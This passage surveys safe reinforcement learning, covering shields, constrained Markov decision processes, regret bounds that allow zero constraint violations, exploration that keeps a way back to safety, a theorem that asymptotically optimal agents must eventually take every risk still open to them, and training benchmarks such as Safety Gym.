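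Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield forbids only what it must to guarantee safety under every behaviour its model allows. If the true inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, the valve could safely open at 95 litres, and the shield's stricter limit would rule out a safe action. Underestimating the inflow is dangerous, because if it could reach 3 litres per second, the shield could allow the valve to open at 93 litres and the tank could overflow.

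### Constrained Markov decision processes

Most of the theory on regret uses a looser definition of safety. A constrained Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a mean reward and mean cost for every action in every state. For a policy π, let V_r(π) be the expected total reward in an episode and V_c(π) the expected total cost. The problem is to

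maximize V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ τ.

A constrained Markov decision process with one state and one step is a bandit problem with a limit on the average cost of a mixture of actions. In both problems, the best policy may have to choose actions at random. Without a constraint, one can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. This method can fail under a limit on the total cost, because whether a costly action is acceptable depends on the costs in other states. The usual method is to solve a linear program whose variables are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action, since expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these probabilities.

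This kind of constraint does not rule out dead ends, which are states with no safe action. Suppose the clinic limits the expected number of serious harms per patient to 0.20 over the two visits. Patients who start with Y suffer 0.10 serious harms on average, and those who start with X suffer 0.35. If X works better, the best policy gives it first to 40% of patients, the most the limit allows (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.20). Out of 10,000 patients, 4,000 then reach a dead end, and about 1,200 of them suffer serious harm at the second visit.

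*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) gives regret bounds for a learner that does not know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. The learner solves an optimistic version of the linear program before each episode. Its regret and its positive-part violation are both of order H²√(S³KT), up to logarithmic factors. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, this is about 7 million over a million episodes, while the maximum possible regret is 10 million.

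They also analysed faster algorithms that penalise the cost and adjust the penalty weight after each episode. For these algorithms they could bound only the net violation, in which episodes below the limit cancel episodes above it, and they left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) cites later work that updates the policy gradually, without a linear program, and still keeps the positive-part violation, which counts only the episodes above the limit, at order √T.

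### No violations with a known safe policy

To meet the limit in every episode, the learner has to start from a policy known to be safe. Let c₀ be the expected cost of that policy and ξ = τ − c₀ its safety margin. The algorithm in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) then repeats four steps.

1. Estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from past episodes.
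2. Raise the estimated rewards and costs of actions that the learner has rarely tried in a given state.
3. If the safe policy's expected cost under these raised estimates is at least halfway from c₀ to τ, play the safe policy.
4. Otherwise, play the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is at most τ.

The increase in cost has to be 1 + HS times as large as in a bandit problem, because an error in predicting the next state affects the cost of all the remaining steps.

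With high probability, no episode's policy breaks the limit, and the regret is of order H³√(S³KT)/ξ plus a term that does not grow with T. Liu and colleagues also consider a learner that knows that some policy has margin ξ but not which one. Its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs, though safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in that total.

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, found that in simulation the cautious algorithm of Liu and colleagues kept playing the safe policy for very long stretches. Their algorithm is also optimistic about the transition probabilities, using the most favourable ones consistent with the data. This lowers the regret bound by a factor of √S. The learner must still begin by playing only the safe policy, for on the order of S²KH⁴/ξ² episodes. In their smallest test problem, with three states, two actions, six steps and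 a margin of 2.4, this is about 4,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Bura and colleagues also simulated a media player that may use a fast connection for only half of the steps on average. Neither cautious algorithm broke the limit. The optimistic algorithm of Efroni and colleagues had lower regret than both but often broke the limit. Bura and colleagues tried several safe policies as starting points, and the less cautious ones gave somewhat lower regret. All these experiments had few states, and the linear program grows with the number of states, so the method doesn't extend to large problems.

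### Large state spaces with linear features

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, removed the dependence on the number of states. They replace the cost with a utility, such as remaining battery charge, whose expected total must be at least b in every episode. Their result rests on these assumptions:

- The learner knows a vector of d features for every state and action, and the probability of each next state is linear in these features, with unknown weights.
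- The mean rewards and utilities are also linear in the features. The learner knows them, though the authors say that extending the method to unknown ones is straightforward.
- There are finitely many actions, every episode starts in the same state, and there is only one constraint.
- The learner knows a policy whose expected utility is at least b + ξ.

In each episode, the algorithm uses regression on past data to calculate an optimistic estimate of future reward, a pessimistic estimate of future utility, and an extra bonus for uncertainty. For a weight λ ≥ 0, it defines a policy that chooses action a with probability proportional to

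exp[(reward estimate + bonus + λ · utility estimate) / κ],

where κ is a small number that controls how random the choice is. A larger λ makes the policy more cautious. The algorithm then selects the policy for the episode.

1. If the policy with the largest allowed λ fails the constraint under the pessimistic estimate, play the known safe policy.
2. Otherwise, if the policy with λ = 0 passes, play that.
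3. Otherwise, repeatedly halve the interval between a λ that fails and one that passes, and play the last policy that passed.

The random choice matters because a policy that always took the best-looking action could change abruptly with a tiny change in λ. With the formula above, a small change ε in λ changes the utility estimate by at most about (TH)^H · ε. Despite this large factor, about H log₂(TH) halvings of the interval are enough, or roughly 230 with 10 steps per episode and a million episodes. An earlier method for the same linear setting needed computation of order T^H and still allowed violations.

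The algorithm plays the known safe policy only while it is unsure about that policy's utility, and each such episode reduces the uncertainty. The total number of these episodes is of order d³H⁴/ξ², times a logarithm of T. With high probability every episode meets the constraint, and the regret is at most of order

H²√(d³T) + d³H⁴/ξ² + H⁴√(d⁵T)/ξ,

up to logarithms. The first term is the regret of a standard algorithm without constraints. The second comes from the episodes that use the safe policy, and the third from the extra bonus that makes up for pessimism. With d = 10, H = 10 and ξ = 1, the third term is 1,000 times the first. It drops below the largest possible regret only after about 100 billion episodes.

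In simulations, regret grew more slowly than T and the algorithm never violated the constraint. The restriction to a single starting state would be serious for a clinic, because patients arrive in different conditions. The method handles only one constraint because its search over the weight λ relies on the policy becoming safer as λ rises. Several constraints would require several weights, and Kitamura and colleagues leave open how to handle that case efficiently.

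If the features are unknown, the learner must also learn them. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) gives a method whose regret and constraint violation both grow like T^(3/4). These bounds leave out the episodes the method runs to learn the features. With 10 steps per episode, it runs 21 episodes for every one in which it deploys its policy, so the violation bound does not limit the harm in most episodes.

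### Which margin matters

The regret bounds for all the strict methods above multiply √T by 1/ξ, where ξ is the margin of the policy that the learner knows. Kitamura and colleagues call it an open question whether this factor is necessary.

Zuo and Stradi answer this for problems in which an adversary may change the rewards from one episode to the next. They distinguish ξ from ρ, the largest margin that any policy has. In their problem, any algorithm that meets the limit in every episode has regret of at least order

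√T/ρ + 1/(ξρ),

and they give an algorithm that matches this up to logarithms, as far as T and the margins are concerned. With ξ = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, the two terms are 10,000 and 1,000, while √T/ξ would be 100,000. A very cautious starting margin therefore adds a fixed amount of regret and does not have to multiply the part that grows.

The √T/ρ term arises because the learner cannot tell within T episodes whether a good action's mean cost is exactly at the limit or about 1/√T above it. To be safe in both cases, it has to play worse actions with a probability of about 1/(ρ√T) in every episode, which adds up to √T/ρ over T episodes.

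The 1/(ξρ) term comes from a case with two promising actions, one safe with margin ρ and the other unsafe, where the learner doesn't know which is which. A policy that is safe whichever action is the unsafe one can play the two with a total probability of only about ξ/ρ. Each play provides information of order ρ², so the learner gains about ξρ of information per episode and needs about 1/(ξρ) episodes to identify the safe action.

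The matching algorithm first looks for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, then uses that policy as its new starting point. During the search, it randomly picks either the known safe policy or a candidate, as OPB does with single actions, and follows that policy for the whole episode. The limit therefore holds only on average over this random choice.

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with T.

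| Method | Known in advance | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | Some safe policy exists | H²√(S³KT) | H²√(S³KT) |
| Liu and colleagues | A safe policy | H³√(S³KT)/ξ | 0 |
| Bura and colleagues | A safe policy | H³S√(KT)/ξ | 0 |
| Kitamura and colleagues | A safe policy and d features | H⁴√(d⁵T)/ξ | 0 |
| Zuo and Stradi | A safe policy | H³S√(KT)/ρ | 0 |

Strict safety may also slow learning in long episodes. Kitamura and colleagues cite a lower bound by Vaswani and others on the number of samples needed to find a good policy. The bound grows faster with the episode length H when the final policy must be strictly safe than when small violations are acceptable.

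### Staying able to return

A cost limit treats harm as something that adds up, but some harm ends learning altogether, as when a helicopter crashes. Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy, and so can recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems would break long before such an algorithm finished exploring.

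One approach to safe exploration requires that the learner be able to return to its starting state if someone recalls it at a random moment. A policy is safe at level 0.9, for example, if the learner could then return with probability at least 0.9. The user chooses the level, because requiring certainty would usually forbid every action.

Under this definition, safety is a property of a whole policy. If each flight has a 1% chance of ending in a crash, a policy with 22 flights is safe at level 0.8, but one with 23 flights is not. A list of approved actions for each state cannot represent this limit unless the state includes the number of flights the helicopter has made.

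The learner must also have a single way back that works whichever possibility is true. If one of two roads home is blocked and the learner does not know which, a way back exists, but the learner may choose the wrong road. Averaging over the possibilities is also misleading. Suppose a door on the way back is equally likely to be always open or always locked. In the average model, each attempt opens the door with probability 50%, so ten attempts succeed with probability 99.9%. But repeated attempts do not help, and the learner gets stuck with probability 50%.

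Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check, so it can miss some safe policies, but it never accepts an unsafe one if the learner's beliefs are correct. It first computes the best policy for returning home, with a penalty for uncertain transitions, then the best exploration policy that keeps the estimated probability of return above the chosen level. The algorithm worked on grids of up to 50 by 100 cells, and they also tested it on simulated exploration of Martian terrain.

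*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines SafeOpt's method of growing a safe region with a return requirement. The learner, such as a rover on an unknown map, enters a new state only if its estimates show that it can also come back.

### Why a guarantee of optimality can be dangerous

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that, under several assumptions, a learner with a very strong guarantee of success must eventually take every risk that stays open to it.

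The learner must be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning that, with probability 1, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. A learner in a trap can meet this requirement, because even the best policy could do no better from there. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) constructs a learner that meets it.

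The paper assumes that the true environment does not offer nearly the maximum reward forever, and calls this assumption "No Heaven". If it did, the learner could stop exploring, because no other policy could do much better.

Given these two premises, the learner has to keep trying everything. However long it has been observing, some computable environment would have produced the same data so far but would give far higher rewards for a course of action the learner has neglected. A learner that stopped testing such courses of action would fail in that environment.

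Suppose a learner keeps encountering a recognizable situation in which following a certain policy for a fixed number of steps would cause some event with probability at least ε. If the learner follows the policy in that situation infinitely often, the event happens with probability 1. With ε = 0.01, the chance of avoiding it through 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 23,000. Otherwise, the situation must stop recurring. If the event is the learner's destruction, the learner ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the latter "incapacitated", since a real-world agent that can no longer destroy itself has probably lost most of its other abilities too.

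The result applies to Thompson sampling in general environments, where the learner draws a complete environment from its posterior and follows the best policy for it over longer and longer intervals. This version has a weaker guarantee, that it is optimal on average over time, but it also has to try everything infinitely often. Rejecting the No Heaven premise does not avoid the conclusion, because Cohen and colleagues prove it without that premise for all existing asymptotically optimal agents.

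One reply is that the result concerns an infinite future and does not specify when a fatal action would occur, so a learner might finish its work long before trying one. This is a fair objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it also means any safety comes from stopping early and not from the algorithm.

Another approach is to assume that the environment is ergodic, which means that no trap is permanent and ordinary exploration is harmless in the long run. Cohen and colleagues object that algorithms built on this assumption may fail catastrophically when it is false, whereas an algorithm that assumes the wrong kind of noise often performs only slightly worse.

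The most practical response is to give up the guarantee of optimality in every environment. A learner confined to an approved list never tests the forbidden actions, so it lacks this guarantee and the theorem does not apply to it, but it incurs the exclusion cost. Cohen and colleagues take a similar approach with an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. In a simple environment with traps, it outperformed both its weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. Its safety still depends on the mentor, as it does for Plaut and colleagues' learner, which asks for help.

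### Deep reinforcement learning

The guarantees above require a small number of states or a known linear structure, and deep reinforcement learning has neither. Many practical algorithms penalize constraint violations and adjust the penalty during training. Efroni and colleagues note that such methods may eventually reach a good policy but have no guarantee for the policies they use along the way.

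Experiments have to report harm during training separately from harm caused by the final policy. Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, measures both the cost per episode and the average cost over the whole of training. Its simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Even a good learner can do a lot of harm during training. If a limit allows 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000, a learner that meets it from the first episode could still take 250,000 unsafe steps in 10 million steps of training.

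Shields can reduce harm during training because they act from the first step. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines them with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, in small grid worlds. In one, the agent must cross slippery ground beside lava, and in another it must avoid an opponent. The software derives a model from the simulator and computes the shield once, before training. On slippery ground there may be no perfectly safe action, so the shield uses the lowest achievable probability of ever touching the lava, and the user sets a threshold. The paper compares several thresholds with unshielded training, averaging five runs each. In the other grid world, the shield is computed for the opponent's worst possible moves, so the agent can concentrate on its task without first learning evasion by being caught. The method needs a simulator whose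 rules the software can read, which a clinic does not have.
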